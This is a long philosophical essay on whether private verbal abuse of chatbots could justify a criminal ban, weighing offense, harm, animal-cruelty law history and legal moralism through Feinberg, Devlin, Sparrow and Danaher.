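Simester and von Hirsch discuss two wrongs that could support a law against offense, one of which is insult. People have a claim, based on human dignity, against treatment meant to demean them. The conduct itself has to be insulting, for example because the speaker intends it as grossly derogatory and others understand it that way. Feeling insulted isn't enough, since anything might cause that feeling, and it isn't required either, since a person who laughs off a vile insult has still been wronged.

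The other wrong is exhibitionism, which they explain as a kind of privacy violation in reverse. Privacy normally lets people keep others out of their personal lives, but people also have an interest in not being dragged into someone else's. A man trying to read his newspaper in the park can complain on this ground about a couple having noisy sex on the grass nearby. Passengers on a crowded train have a milder complaint about a couple arguing over the details of their failing romance.

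In both cases the offender fails to respect a particular person. Simester and von Hirsch distinguish their principle from legal moralism by requiring conduct that wrongs someone, so conduct that is merely wrong doesn't qualify.

The Replika user's chats involve neither wrong. He insults a chatbot that, by assumption, cannot be demeaned, and he makes no one listen. This is because he has no audience, not because he is at home. A host who exposes himself at a dinner party wrongs his guests even in his own house. The Replika user did describe the abuse to a reporter, but a complaint about that would be about the telling, not the chats.

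Simester and von Hirsch don't claim that their list is complete, so a defender of the ban could look for a wrong not on it that a person can suffer without hearing the abuse. A person can be wronged without knowing it. In another of their examples, a thief takes a worthless old shirt that its owner has forgotten. The owner never notices, but the thief still wrongs him by violating his right to his property, regardless of how he feels.

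Unseen chatbot abuse could wrong the woman in this way only if it violated a right she has whether or not she finds out. That right would then be the reason for the law, and her offense would add little. Without such a right, she is objecting to a wrong that isn't done to her. Simester and von Hirsch themselves say that bare-knowledge offense seems to resemble moralism, since offense normally requires someone to be aware of the conduct.

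### The link to harm

They also consider, more tentatively, a second condition, that perhaps the law should punish offensive wrongs only if they also lead to harm. A criminal law takes options away from people, and it is easiest to justify when the conduct it prohibits would take options away from someone else. The offenses that seem the best candidates for punishment, such as racial insult and indecent exposure, tend to cause harm anyway. The table compares their examples of how this happens with private chatbot abuse.

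| How offense can lead to harm | Simester and von Hirsch's example | Private chatbot abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to mind or body | Victims of racism suffer breakdowns or illnesses linked to high blood pressure | Possible if someone close to the case finds out; unlikely for a newspaper reader |
| Loss of self-respect or of a sense of belonging | Racial insults wear down the people they target | Nobody receives the insult |
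| Changes in how third parties behave | Racist speech leads listeners to value a minority less | Nobody is listening, though the abuse may change the user |
| Precautions | People who expect to see sex on the bus stop taking it | Nobody has to give up a public place, though some people may avoid the user |

Simester and von Hirsch consider precautions the most important of these. Someone who gives up the bus loses a useful way to get around, even if she never sees the couple. A neighbor who learned about the Replika user might likewise pay to move away. But precautions count only if they are a justified response to conduct that was already wrong for some other reason. A man who hates seeing a woman walk her dog down his street might stay indoors every morning and put up fences, but that gives the state no reason to stop her. So moving away doesn't make the abuse a wrong against the neighbor.

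### A chatbot made from a real person

On October 2, 2024, Drew Crecente got a Google alert about his daughter Jennifer Ann, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. According to the Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), a Character.AI user had made a chatbot with her full name and yearbook photo, and its profile falsely described her as a video game journalist. Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* reports that Crecente had never consented to the use of her likeness. He emailed the company, his brother posted about it on X, and the company announced the same day that it was deleting the character. The Daily Dot reports that the chatbot had received 69 inquiries by the time it was removed.

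This case involved imitation rather than abuse. Crecente never started a conversation with the chatbot, and he told The Washington Post that the errors in the profile were beside the point. He was distressed that a company was hosting, and perhaps making money from, a chatbot with his murdered daughter's name. He called it "patently offensive and harmful to the friends and family" in his letter to Character.AI.

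The father has a much better complaint than a member of the public who merely disapproves. Like Feinberg's widow, he has a personal tie to the person concerned. He also had more than bare knowledge, because he saw the public profile where somebody had put his daughter's name and face for any visitor to use.

Suppose a user had opened this chatbot in private and acted out her murder, and Crecente later learned of it through a leak. He would clearly have more to complain about than a stranger would. But it is hard to say what further wrong the user did to him, since the user didn't address him and may not have known he existed.

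A family may have a claim that nobody treat their dead child with contempt. If so, the user violated it when he typed the words, and would have done so even if the chat had never leaked. The father's pain would make the discovery terrible, but as with the forgotten shirt, the act would be wrong without it. Or the family's claim may only be that nobody confront them with such contempt. In that case, their complaint is against whoever leaked the chat and the person who published the profile.

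The wider claim would be hard to accept as a basis for criminal law. A man who hated a dead colleague may curse him in a diary or imagine killing him, and few people would want the police to act on the family's behalf. A chatbot that pleads for its life under a dead girl's name is far more disturbing, but much of the difference comes from the imitation, which somebody had to build and a company had to host. A rule against imitating private people without consent would remove the opportunity for the abuse, and would also cover the "friendly" chatbot that Crecente actually found, which a ban on abuse would have left online. Crecente has asked for similar measures. His letter demanded that the company block any further attempts to re-create Jennifer, and he told the Post he was looking for ways to stop AI companies from hurting other families of crime victims.

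The case is stronger if the chatbot imitates a living person. A man might build one from his former girlfriend's photos and messages and degrade it every night. He is directing his contempt at her, and if he sent her the transcripts, he would plainly be insulting her. While he keeps them to himself, he is closer to someone who curses her in an empty room. She can still object to his use of her photos and private messages, but that objection would apply even if he treated the copy tenderly. She may also have good reason to be afraid of him.

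A law based on these complaints would cover only chatbots that imitate identifiable people. Some of these chatbots, such as the Nicki Minaj and Elon Musk imitations on Character.AI, imitate celebrities whom people insult openly every day. The law would not cover an ordinary companion chatbot with an invented name and face, however badly its user treated it.

### Personas marked as women or minorities

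A chatbot that imitates no specific person can still present itself as a woman or as a member of a minority. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier studies often found gendered verbal abuse of chatbots with feminine personas, and some Replika users boasted of calling theirs gendered slurs. A woman could say that these slurs insult her too, just as a racist joke insults people it doesn't name. Her complaint would not depend on a family tie, so any woman could make it.

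Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, gives a detailed version of this argument for robots. He imagines a lifelike female robot that can refuse sex, struggle and cry out that the user is raping it. Nobody can literally rape the robot, because it feels nothing, but Sparrow argues that forcing sex on it represents the rape of a woman. Otherwise, he reasons, there would be little point in building or using such a robot. He thinks the act therefore expresses disrespect for women, whether or not it leads anyone to commit a rape. He mentions only in a note that psychological abuse of robots might be wrong for similar reasons, but the argument carries over to words fairly easily, because a sexist slur typed to a chatbot gets its meaning from people's use of it against women.

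Sparrow argues that what an act represents depends on what other people in the community would infer if they "witness or learn about it". On this view, one user's unusual motives can't change what his insults represent, even if he has nothing against women and simply enjoys insulting software.

Other writers make stronger claims about what contempt for a group can do. Sparrow cites Catharine MacKinnon and Rae Langton, who argue that pornography is itself a way of subordinating and silencing women, as well as a cause of their subordination and silencing. The legal scholar Charles Lawrence, whom Simester and von Hirsch discuss, argues that racist speech also sends a message to society at large that a minority is unworthy of taking full part in it. Listeners who believe the message may stop taking members of that minority seriously.

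The obvious reply is that an act nobody sees insults nobody, because an insult needs someone to receive it. Simester and von Hirsch treat offense as a communicative wrong for this reason, and Lawrence's argument depends on listeners. An unseen act may still have a meaning. Although a symbol needs an interpreter, as Danaher notes in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017), on Sparrow's account the act means whatever people would take it to mean if they learned of it, just as a diary has a meaning even if only its author has read it. But a man who fills a locked diary with sexist remarks hasn't yet insulted anyone, even though he is a sexist. If a reporter describes the diary, women will learn what he thinks of them, though he never told them.

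Sparrow's argument leaves room for this reply. He says that without a claim about effects on behavior, the view that enjoying such representations is wrong has to rely on virtue ethics, which judges people by their character. By that standard, a man who has enjoyed degrading female chatbots for years is sexist and cruel even if no one ever finds out. That judgment is plausible, but it doesn't identify a woman he has wronged, and a law based on it would punish him for his character.

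The argument is stronger when it is about a practice rather than one man's chats. If everyone knew that millions of men abused chatbots in this way, and that companies designed female personas to put up with it, women could reasonably draw conclusions about how their society regards them. Simester and von Hirsch similarly argue that racial insults are worse when they are widespread and hard to avoid, because the victim then comes into conflict with her community as well as with one rude person. Sparrow also thinks his argument has more force against a practice that designers, companies and governments make possible than against a series of individual acts. He is most critical of the designers. Building a robot for simulated rape takes a team, money and sustained effort, so he thinks it expresses much more contempt than using one does, even if nobody ever uses the robot.

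This gives women a serious complaint against a company that designs and advertises such a persona, but a weaker one against a user who tells nobody. His chats affect women's standing only if other people find out about them and react in certain ways. Simester and von Hirsch think it is usually unjust to condemn someone for harm that depends on other people's choices. They make an exception for racial insult because the speaker has already wronged the person he insults. That exception doesn't cover the private user, who hasn't insulted any person.

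The law would also have strange gaps. It would cover slurs against a chatbot with a woman's name and face, but not the same cruelty toward a male persona or a cartoon robot. Sparrow suggests that engineers could avoid much of the problem by making sex robots look like machines, and by the same argument companies could give chatbots robotic personas. The Replika user could then be as cruel as before, which would hardly satisfy a woman who objects to his cruelty as well as his sexism.

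### Fear of what the user may do next

People may also be afraid that a man who spends hours degrading a chatbot will do the same to a person. His partner has the most reason to worry, followed by the women he dates and anyone else who lives with him. They may well be disgusted too, but their fear is of harm. If he is dangerous, he is just as dangerous to a partner who has never heard of the chats, and perhaps more so, because she takes no precautions. A law based on this danger could therefore cover chatbot abuse that nobody discovers.

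Such a law could apply before the user hurt anyone. Simester and von Hirsch point out that a speed limit applies even to a champion racing driver on an empty road, because the law has to deal with typical risks. Many countries punish people for carrying burglary tools in the street at night without a lawful excuse, since they might use them. A defender of the ban could argue that abusing a chatbot is practice for abusing a person, but she would need evidence that it typically makes users more dangerous.

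*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) provides a little evidence. The researchers recruited Americans with supervisory jobs to work with ChatGPT on two tasks, including a public statement for a toy company with a safety problem. They randomly assigned people to praise ChatGPT, blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, express anger at it, or stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a testing step. They were supposed to write it without AI, and the researchers used a hidden instruction in the text to identify 19 people who had used it anyway and discarded their emails.

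151 observations remained. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility, compared with 1.21 for emails from people who had praised it. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is better evidence of causation than the correlation Strait et al. found on Twitter. But the reported difference is between blame and praise, so it may be that praising ChatGPT made people kinder, not that blaming it made them more hostile. An unfriendly email written a few minutes after a short exercise is also far less serious than violence, and the experiment can't show what years of voluntary abuse would do.

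Sparrow believes that people who associate simulated rape with pleasure will be more likely to commit real rape, and compares the effect to that of Coca-Cola advertising. But he admits that decades of argument and thousands of studies on violent video games and pornography have produced no consensus.

A private chat can contain a warning. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems identified the ChatGPT account of the person later suspected of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company banned the account, and its staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The attack, in February 2026, killed eight people and injured 27, as The Standard reports. In September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school sued OpenAI, claiming that it could have prevented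 the shooting by warning the police (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

The lawsuits are about violence against people, not rudeness to ChatGPT. OpenAI's published test for going to the police is whether reviewers find an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A law against chatbot abuse would be a poor way to find dangerous users, because most people who swear at a chatbot fall far short of that test and a polite user can meet it.

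Chats can be evidence of danger without being a crime. If a man who degrades a chatbot copy of his former girlfriend also rehearses strangling it and asks it when she gets home from work, a court has good reason to order him to stay away from her, and it can do so without a ban on chatbot abuse.

On present evidence, fear supports action only against the small share of private abuse that points to a threat against a real person, though better evidence could change this.

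## Private cruelty: a victim, or a wrong without one

A defender of the ban can point out that the law already punishes some private cruelty. In France, a man who tortures a dog behind a locked door commits a crime even if nobody sees or hears him. Few liberals object, so most seem to accept that cruelty can be a crime without a witness. The woman who read about the Replika user can then ask why cruelty to a chatbot should be different.

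### The man on the ranch

In *Social Philosophy* (1973), Feinberg imagined an intelligent and sensitive man, John Doe, who loves to see living things suffer. Doe would regret torturing a human being, so he uses animals. At first he lives in a rooming house, where every night he locks his door, draws the blind and beats a dog to death. The neighbors hear the shrieks, and when his landlady finds out, the shock puts her in the hospital. Doe is sorry to have harmed people, so he buys a five-hundred-acre ranch, moves into a house at its unpopulated center, and spends every evening torturing his own animals to death.

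At the ranch there are no neighbors to disturb and no landlady to shock. Feinberg sees three ways to respond:

1. Permit it. The animals are Doe's property, and what he does with his property in private is nobody else's concern if he causes no nuisance.
2. Punish it as immorality. Doe harms no other person's interests, but his conduct is plainly wrong and the law plainly shouldn't allow it, so legal moralism has to supplement the harm principle.
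3. Extend the harm principle to animals. The law then stops Doe in order to protect the animals, not to enforce morality as such.

Feinberg finds the third option the most inviting, but he notes that people control animals' movements, exploit their labor and slaughter them, all of which would be harm if they did it to human beings. As a compromise, he proposes to recognize one supreme interest of animals, freedom from cruelly or wantonly inflicted pain, and to count only invasions of that interest as harm.

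None of the three options relies on offense. People would be horrified if they heard about the ranch, but what is happening to the animals is reason enough for a law even if no one hears about it.

The first option gives up the nearly universal judgment that the law should stop Doe. The second keeps that judgment but lets the state punish immorality as such. Only the third keeps both the judgment and a liberal view of the criminal law. It also fits the case better. Suppose Doe had filled his house with mechanical dogs that yelped when he hit them. His taste would be just as ugly, but far fewer people would be sure that the police should stop him.

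The reason for causing pain helps decide whether the pain is justified, a question that arises only when there is pain. This is a reply to those who could object that the word "wantonly" lets moralism back in. A farmer and Doe may cause an animal the same pain, and Feinberg counts only what Doe does as harm, apparently because of his motive. Harm to people works in a similar way. A surgeon and a torturer may both cut a man open, but only the torturer wrongs him.

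### Laws that depended on an audience

Several early laws against animal cruelty protected people's feelings more than those of the animals. In 1850, General Jacques de Grammont, a member of the French National Assembly, proposed punishing the abuse of animals in public or in private. According to *On the history and legacy of the Grammont Act* (Aït Ahmed and Jameron, 2023), another member, Desfontaines, introduced an amendment that limited the law to public acts. This left owners free to use and abuse their property in private, while sparing other people the sight. The final text, the *Loi du 2 juillet 1850*, punished people who mistreated domestic animals "publiquement et abusivement" (publicly and abusively) with a fine of 5 to 15 francs and possibly one to five days in jail.

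When bullfight organizers were taken to court in the 1890s, they relied partly on this condition, arguing that an arena was not a public place. France's highest court held that bullfighting was illegal under the act, but local courts in the south kept siding with the organizers. The bull would have suffered just as much whether or not the arena was public.

Millénaire 3, a publication of the Lyon metropolitan authority, holds that the law aimed only to spare people the sight of animals suffering. Aït Ahmed and Jameron think it also recognized cruelty as a harm to the animals themselves, because earlier French law had punished it only when it cost the owner money. The law's limit to public acts fits the first view better. A 1959 decree replaced the law and covered unnecessary mistreatment in public or private. Aït Ahmed and Jameron regard the decree as the point at which French law finally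 took account of an animal's own interest in not being abused. Today serious cruelty, public or private, carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

German law went through a stage that is closer to bare-knowledge offense. Walcher (2026), in *Historische Entwicklung der Strafbarkeit der Tierquälerei im deutschen Recht*, traces it to Prussia's code of 1851, which covered only public cruelty, meaning cruelty that other people could perceive. Animal protection societies complained that this seemed to condone cruelty at home. The German code of 1871 therefore applied to anyone who maliciously tormented or brutally mistreated animals either publicly or in a way that caused offense. A private act could now be a crime, but only if it had actually offended somebody. Courts and nearly all scholars agreed that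 likely offense wasn't enough.

Opinions differed on whether the offended person had to perceive the act itself. Walcher sides with those who thought seeing its results was enough, since otherwise hidden cruelty would have gone unpunished as before. A scholar writing in 1893 described a butcher who, in a rage, hacks off a bull's leg inside his shop. The bull happens to get loose and runs bellowing through the streets on its bleeding stump. On Walcher's view, the butcher is guilty because what he did offends people in the street. If the bull had died in the shop and nobody had found out, he would have committed no crime under this provision. A Bavarian court held in 1905 that a causal link between the act and the offense was enough. Taken literally, that could cover people who had only heard about the act.

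In May 1933 Germany dropped both conditions and raised the maximum penalty from six weeks' detention to six months in prison. An animal protection act followed in November, with penalties of up to two years. Its official rationale was that animals must be protected for their own sake. The Nazi government that passed these laws had already used animal protection as a cover for an antisemitic ban on kosher slaughter. But the idea of punishing private cruelty was older. A 1909 draft code did not require publicity or offense, and the wording of May 1933 matched a 1925 draft. The November act remained in force after the war until West Germany replaced it in 1972.

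| Law | Public cruelty | Private cruelty that offends someone | Private cruelty nobody discovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1851 | Crime | No crime | No crime |
| France, 1850 | Crime | No crime | No crime |
| Germany, 1871 | Crime | Crime | No crime |
| Germany, from May 1933 | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| France, from 1959 | Crime | Crime | Crime |

Before Switzerland had a national law, its cantons had a similar mixture of cruelty laws. According to Tier im Recht (2005), a Swiss animal-law foundation, Bern, Glarus and Zug punished cruelty only if it had caused offense, while Fribourg, Geneva and Valais punished it only if it was public. The usual reason for both conditions was to protect spectators' feelings.

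A law based on people's feelings can protect an animal only when somebody finds out about the abuse. To cover hidden cruelty, legislators had to write the law for the animal's sake instead. A moralist could reply that they may have decided to punish wickedness wherever it occurred. The German act of November 1933 gives some support to this view, because it defined brutal mistreatment partly by the offender's callous attitude. But it also required significant pain or suffering, so a callous man who beat a stuffed toy committed no crime under it.

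Mamak's proposal to ban violence against life-like robots in public resembles the French law of 1850, which banned cruelty to animals only when it was public. Animals had interests of their own, which gave legislators a reason to drop that condition a century later. Legislators would have no such reason with a robot or chatbot that feels nothing, so a ban on public violence against robots need not lead to a ban on private violence.

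### A chatbot in the dog's place

Suppose Doe switches from tormenting animals to tormenting a chatbot that can suffer. Feinberg's third option then applies much as it did to the dog. The law would have a victim to protect, and it could cover abuse that nobody ever discovered. Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, likewise thinks the case for criminalization would be "much more straightforward" if robots had moral status.

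Public offense would then be redundant, because the law would already have a better reason to act. If legislators made offense a condition of the crime, they would repeat the mistake of 1871 and protect only the chatbots whose abuse somebody discovered.

A law to protect chatbots from suffering might also look quite different from a ban on chatbot abuse. People can be fairly sure that a beating hurts a dog, but nobody knows whether insults would hurt a chatbot. If a chatbot suffered from answering the same question ten thousand times, the law would have to cover polite customers and might have little to do with the Replika user.

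If the chatbot can't suffer, the third option is ruled out. Feinberg extends the harm principle to animals because they have an interest in not feeling pain. A chatbot without feelings has no such interest, even if it writes "please stop".

It is uncertain whether a chatbot can be a victim, but a legislator could still reason from the risk of harm. Feinberg held that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the law may prevent it. He was thinking of victims who certainly exist, though, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a chatbot can be harmed at all. Even a small chance may justify a precaution that burdens people little, such as Anthropic's feature that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, but sending someone to prison would require much better evidence. The reason for either measure is concern for the chatbot, so people's offense adds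 nothing. Their offense isn't evidence that the chatbot suffers either, because people react to how lifelike a machine seems.

### Devlin's shared morality

If the chatbot feels nothing, the law can either permit the abuse or punish it as immorality. Feinberg uses his dilemma to accuse people who want to punish unseen, harmless conduct of relying on legal moralism without admitting it, so it is no objection to someone who openly accepts legal moralism.

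Devlin may not have been a moralist in the strict sense. He thought suppressing vice was as much the law's business as suppressing subversion, because shared convictions are the "invisible bonds" of a society. Feinberg reads this as a version of the harm principle in which society is the victim.

According to Cane's *Taking Law Seriously* (2006), Hart found two arguments in Devlin. The first is that a society may enforce its morality to keep itself from falling apart. Hart objected that Devlin had produced no evidence that it would fall apart otherwise. The second is that a society may enforce its morality to preserve its way of life. Hart objected that this could justify enforcing any values, good or bad, as long as enough people held them.

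Feinberg attacks the comparison with subversion. People who want to change a government can amend the constitution or win an election, and a subversive uses bribery or violence instead. Morality has no constitution or elected legislators, so it is much less clear what would count as subverting it. Feinberg adds that if it is illegitimate to change people's morals by force instead of argument, then the state acts illegitimately when it punishes harmless conduct to shape their beliefs. The Replika user isn't trying to change anyone's morals.

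Devlin is less useful to a defender of the ban than his reputation suggests, because he set limits on when the law should enforce morality. Cane points out that Devlin did not think common opinion alone could justify making something a crime. Devlin relied on the view of "reasonable" or "right-minded" people, which he didn't believe an opinion poll could measure. He also wanted legislators to tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allowed, to be cautious when morals were changing, to respect privacy, and to distinguish moral obligations from moral ideals.

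A ban on private chatbot abuse does badly by these standards. It would apply to what people type at home, and it would turn attitudes that are only a few years old into criminal law. Many people think a decent person wouldn't degrade a chatbot, but they may regard this as an ideal of character rather than a duty. And it is hard to believe that a society would collapse because some people insult software in private.

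### Stephen and the argument from sentencing

James Fitzjames Stephen thought that some acts are so wicked that the law must prevent them "at any cost to the offender", even if nobody else needs protection from them. His argument doesn't depend on any claim about society falling apart. Feinberg calls Stephen's view pure moralism, because it treats punishing sin as an end in itself.

But Stephen didn't want to punish every vice. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg notes that Stephen thought charges of ingratitude or perfidy would be too vague to prove or disprove, and enormously expensive to investigate. Stephen wanted the law to act against unchastity only in forms everyone regards as "monstrous and horrible". Some scenes people act out with chatbots might meet that standard. Calling a companion app stupid every evening is much closer to ingratitude, and a court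 would struggle to tell it from a joke or a test.

Stephen's subtlest argument, which Devlin later used against Hart, is about sentencing. Judges give heavier sentences for wicked motives, and hardly any liberal wants them to stop. But if the criminal law exists only to prevent harm and offense, wickedness should make no difference, and a judge should punish one thief more than another only if that thief stole more. It seems liberals must either reject this practice or admit that the law already punishes immorality.

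Hart replied that what conduct the law may punish and how severely it may do so are separate questions. But Devlin thought both were parts of a single question, what justifies the sentence, and that if a man's morals are not the law's concern, the law can't punish him for his immorality.

Feinberg gives two replies. The first develops Hart's point by distinguishing what an institution is for from how it treats people fairly, a distinction he illustrates with football. He compares two carefully planned murders, one committed to end the suffering of an old man who had asked to die, the other out of greed. The murderers are equally guilty of breaking the law, but condemning them equally would be unfair because one is much less to blame.

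His second reply, which he considers more fundamental, relies on grievance morality. Liberals never said the criminal law had no moral purpose, since protecting people's rights is one. But it doesn't follow that the law should serve every moral purpose, just as "all dogs are animals" doesn't imply "all animals are dogs."

The limit that rules out a heavier sentence for the ogling jaywalker would not help Doe. If the law protects animals, a judge sentencing him could consider his delight in their pain, because that delight makes him dangerous to them.

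Moralists accept that sentences also depend on things other than wickedness. Feinberg imagines a judge who fines one driver $25 for illegal parking and then, as a traffic crisis gets worse, fines another $100 for the same offense. The second driver is no worse a person than the first. Anyone who wants the law to deter people, whether from harm or from vice, has to accept some conflict between deterrence and desert.

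Sentencing practice therefore supports moralists less than they hoped. It shows that wickedness can matter once a person has done something the law may punish on other grounds, but it does not show that wickedness alone is enough to justify punishment.

### Evils that are bad for no one

Feinberg can accept that harmless acts can be bad. He uses the term "free-floating evil" for something that is bad, but not for anyone in particular, and that wrongs no one. He doubts that any example would convince everybody, but he suggests private incest between a 38-year-old mother and her 21-year-old son, with contraception and full consent. He also mentions defaming people who died long ago, pandering to other people's debased tastes for profit, and squashing beetles in the wild on a whim. If chatbots feel nothing, private abuse of them is a good candidate for a free-floating evil, because one can think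 it bad that a man spends his evenings this way without being able to name anyone for whom it is bad.

A moralist may argue that the world would be better without private evils and that the threat of punishment would reduce their number. *Social Philosophy* considers this argument, along with the idea that punishment wipes past sins from the universe's moral record. Feinberg objects that this second idea, like talk of getting even, has no clear meaning without a victim. He also thinks deterrence would require far too great a sacrifice, because the authorities would have to look into everyone's locked rooms, and even then they would secure only outward conformity.

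Another possible victim is whoever made the rule. If God forbids all cruelty, the user has disobeyed God. Feinberg is not sure that disobedience alone wrongs the person who gave the command. When a boy steals candy from a playmate, his parents may be angry, but the playmate is the one he has wronged. And even if private vice wrongs God, no politician has a convincing claim to punish people on God's behalf.

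In 1987 Feinberg claimed only that the law shouldn't aim to prevent free-floating evils, if there are any. A year later, in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, the last volume of his study, he conceded that some of these evils are real and that preventing them could in principle be a reason for a criminal law, though hardly ever one strong enough to outweigh a person's liberty.

This concession affects his dilemma, which gives the wrongness of a harmless act no weight. If that wrongness has a little weight, a defender of the ban could try to add it to the weight of the public's offense. But the abuse distresses people because they think it wrong, so counting both the wrong and the distress comes close to counting the same objection twice. Even together, they would have to outweigh a man's freedom to type what he likes in his own home.

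Robert George, an American legal philosopher, disputes how much that freedom is worth. He criticized *Harmless Wrongdoing* in a 1990 review, *Moralistic Liberalism and Legal Moralism*, and set out his own position in *Making Men Moral* (1993). George thinks autonomy is valuable only because people need it to choose well, so the freedom to do something worthless and wrong has little value. If he is right, Feinberg gives liberty too much weight. Liberals who give autonomy that much weight also rely on a contested moral view, as moralists do.

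Unlike Devlin, George thinks a society may enforce only moral beliefs that are true, so it can't enforce a belief just because it is shared. He also thinks laws can't make anyone good, because people become good only by choosing rightly for the right reasons. But he thinks laws can help indirectly by keeping people from corrupting themselves further, removing bad examples, teaching, and protecting what he calls a society's "moral ecology".

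George is right that Feinberg's weighing depends on the value of autonomy. But most of the benefits George expects from morals laws are weaker when the conduct is secret. A man who tells no one about his chats sets no bad example, and he affects the moral ecology only if his character changes how he treats other people. That would be an effect on others, and there is little evidence of it so far. The remaining benefit is keeping the man from corrupting himself. A liberal will see this as a kind of paternalism, and George also accepts that tolerating vice can be prudent when enforcement would do more damage.

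### Danaher's argument about robots

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher applied legal moralism to machines in his paper on robotic rape and child sexual abuse. By a sex robot he means a device for sexual use that has a humanoid form, can move and has some artificial intelligence. He assumes that nobody can wrong the robot, and he begins with "purely robotic" acts, which make users neither more nor less likely to attack a person. His argument has two premises:

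1. The criminal law may regulate morally wrong conduct even if it has no harmful effects on other people.
2. Purely robotic acts of rape and child sexual abuse are wrong in a way that the law may regulate.
3. Therefore the criminal law may regulate these acts.

Danaher presents this as a tentative case that other considerations could defeat. He assumes his first premise for the sake of argument, though he has a lot of sympathy for the liberal theories that reject it. He later wrote on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), that he "did not strongly endorse" the argument.

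**The law and harmless wrongs.** Danaher draws on two philosophers to support the first premise. Steven Wall argues that if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also protect their moral character, because a good life requires self-respect, which requires good moral habits. Antony Duff thinks the law may punish "public wrongs", which are immoral acts that call for a collective response and deserve public condemnation.

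The obvious objection to Wall is that people should be free to shape their own characters. Wall answers that a law can make an option harder to take without removing it, and may even increase the freedom of someone with a compulsive desire. This answer supports warnings and taxes better than it supports a criminal ban, and it hardly applies to a user who could stop whenever he liked. Wall's argument also starts from the user's own well-being, so a reader who rejects paternalism has no reason to accept it.

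**Why the acts would be wrong.** For the second premise, Danaher starts with an easy case. In 1986 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of a man who thought he had illegal drugs when the powder was harmless vegetable matter. Danaher thinks the law could equally punish someone who believed that a robot was a real child. Likewise, a man who threatened a chatbot he believed was a real woman would have tried to threaten a person, but the Replika user knew it was a chatbot.

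For people who know they are using a machine, Danaher relies on Stephanie Patridge's work on video games. She discusses two games that reward the player for committing rape, and argues that their images have an "incorrigible social meaning", which nobody can reasonably deny in a society with a long history of sexual violence. She infers that a player who enjoys them either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what they mean. Danaher thinks both inferences are stronger with robots, because the user acts with his own body rather than through a character on a screen.

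Another philosopher, Gert Gooskens, objects to moral judgments of this kind about games, arguing that players only act "as if" they intended what happens on the screen. Danaher replies that robots involve direct physical contact. He cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table or hit someone's knee with a fake hammer, even though they knew it would do no damage. He concludes that people who enjoy such acts with robots either lack a normal moral reaction or have learned to suppress it. But people can suppress a normal reaction for good reasons, as medical students do when they learn to cut into bodies.

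A more serious difficulty is that Patridge's argument is about what an act reveals about a person's character, while Wall's principle is about what damages it. If a man enjoys a simulated rape because he is already callous, the act is evidence of a bad character but may not have made it worse. Punishing him would then punish him for his character. Duff's principle avoids this problem, and Danaher argues that insensitivity to sexual violence is a public matter even when the act is private. By that reasoning, though, a man who writes racist jokes in a locked diary has also committed a public wrong.

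Danaher then drops the assumption that the acts have no effects on other people. If robots led to more sexual violence, the case for a ban would be stronger, and liberals could accept it too. If they reduced it, he would give up the case, because attacks on real people are much worse. The evidence on pornography is mixed, and he expects the same for robots. Even if the evidence is mixed, he suggests, a ban might help teach men to take a refusal seriously.

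By this point his argument rests on more than moralism. A later version on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, explicitly assumes that sex robots with harmful symbolism will have negative consequences. Chatterjee also argues from harm, rather than from immorality as such, in proposing new offenses for child sex dolls and robots.

A chatbot has no body and can't move, so it falls outside Danaher's definition of a robot. A Replika user often types as himself and not through a character, which makes him more like the robot's user than like the gamer. But he touches nothing and only exchanges words, so the comparison with the robot's user is still imperfect.

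The greater obstacle is that these arguments may not cover most chatbot abuse. Patridge's argument might apply to a user who acts out a rape in text or heaps racist slurs on a persona, but it is far from clear that more typical abuse, such as calling a chatbot worthless, has a meaning of this kind. Danaher faces a similar problem with violence. The philosopher Morgan Luck has pointed out that many people accept virtual murder but condemn virtual child abuse, and that the difference is hard to justify. Danaher acknowledges his argument may imply that the law could also punish people who "kill" robots for fun, and he doesn't want to commit himself to this. So even his moralist argument gives only doubtful support to a law against cruelty to machines in general.

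### What the moralist still has to show

Even if nine out of ten people in a survey deplored chatbot abuse, a moralist would still need an argument that it is wrong. Hart distinguished the morality a group accepts from the principles used to criticize it, and the survey would measure only what people accept. Stephen's contemporaries, for example, confidently deplored homosexual acts. People's reactions are at most a reason to look for an argument.

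The moralist could begin with Feinberg's concession that glee is an unfitting response to another's pain, much as an orange shirt clashes with shocking pink trousers. She can add that it is also wrong to enjoy the appearance of pain, even if nobody is in pain. This is plausible, and it explains why one can despise the Replika user without believing that his chatbot suffers.

But a man who lies in bed imagining the same scenes also enjoys the appearance of pain, and few moralists want to punish daydreams. She would have to explain what the chatbot adds. Perhaps the user shows more determination than a daydreamer, because he keeps up the cruelty for hours against something that answers and pleads. But a novelist who spends a week on a torture scene shows at least as much, and writes the victim's pleas herself.

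The moralist will say that the novelist doesn't enjoy cruelty for its own sake. The crime would then depend on motive, and people can write the same words for very different reasons. A woman whose father abused her might ask a chatbot to play him, then scream at it for an hour and threaten revenge. Her transcript could look worse than the Replika user's. To tell them apart, a court would have to find out why each of them did it, and Stephen wanted to keep such vague charges out of the criminal law.

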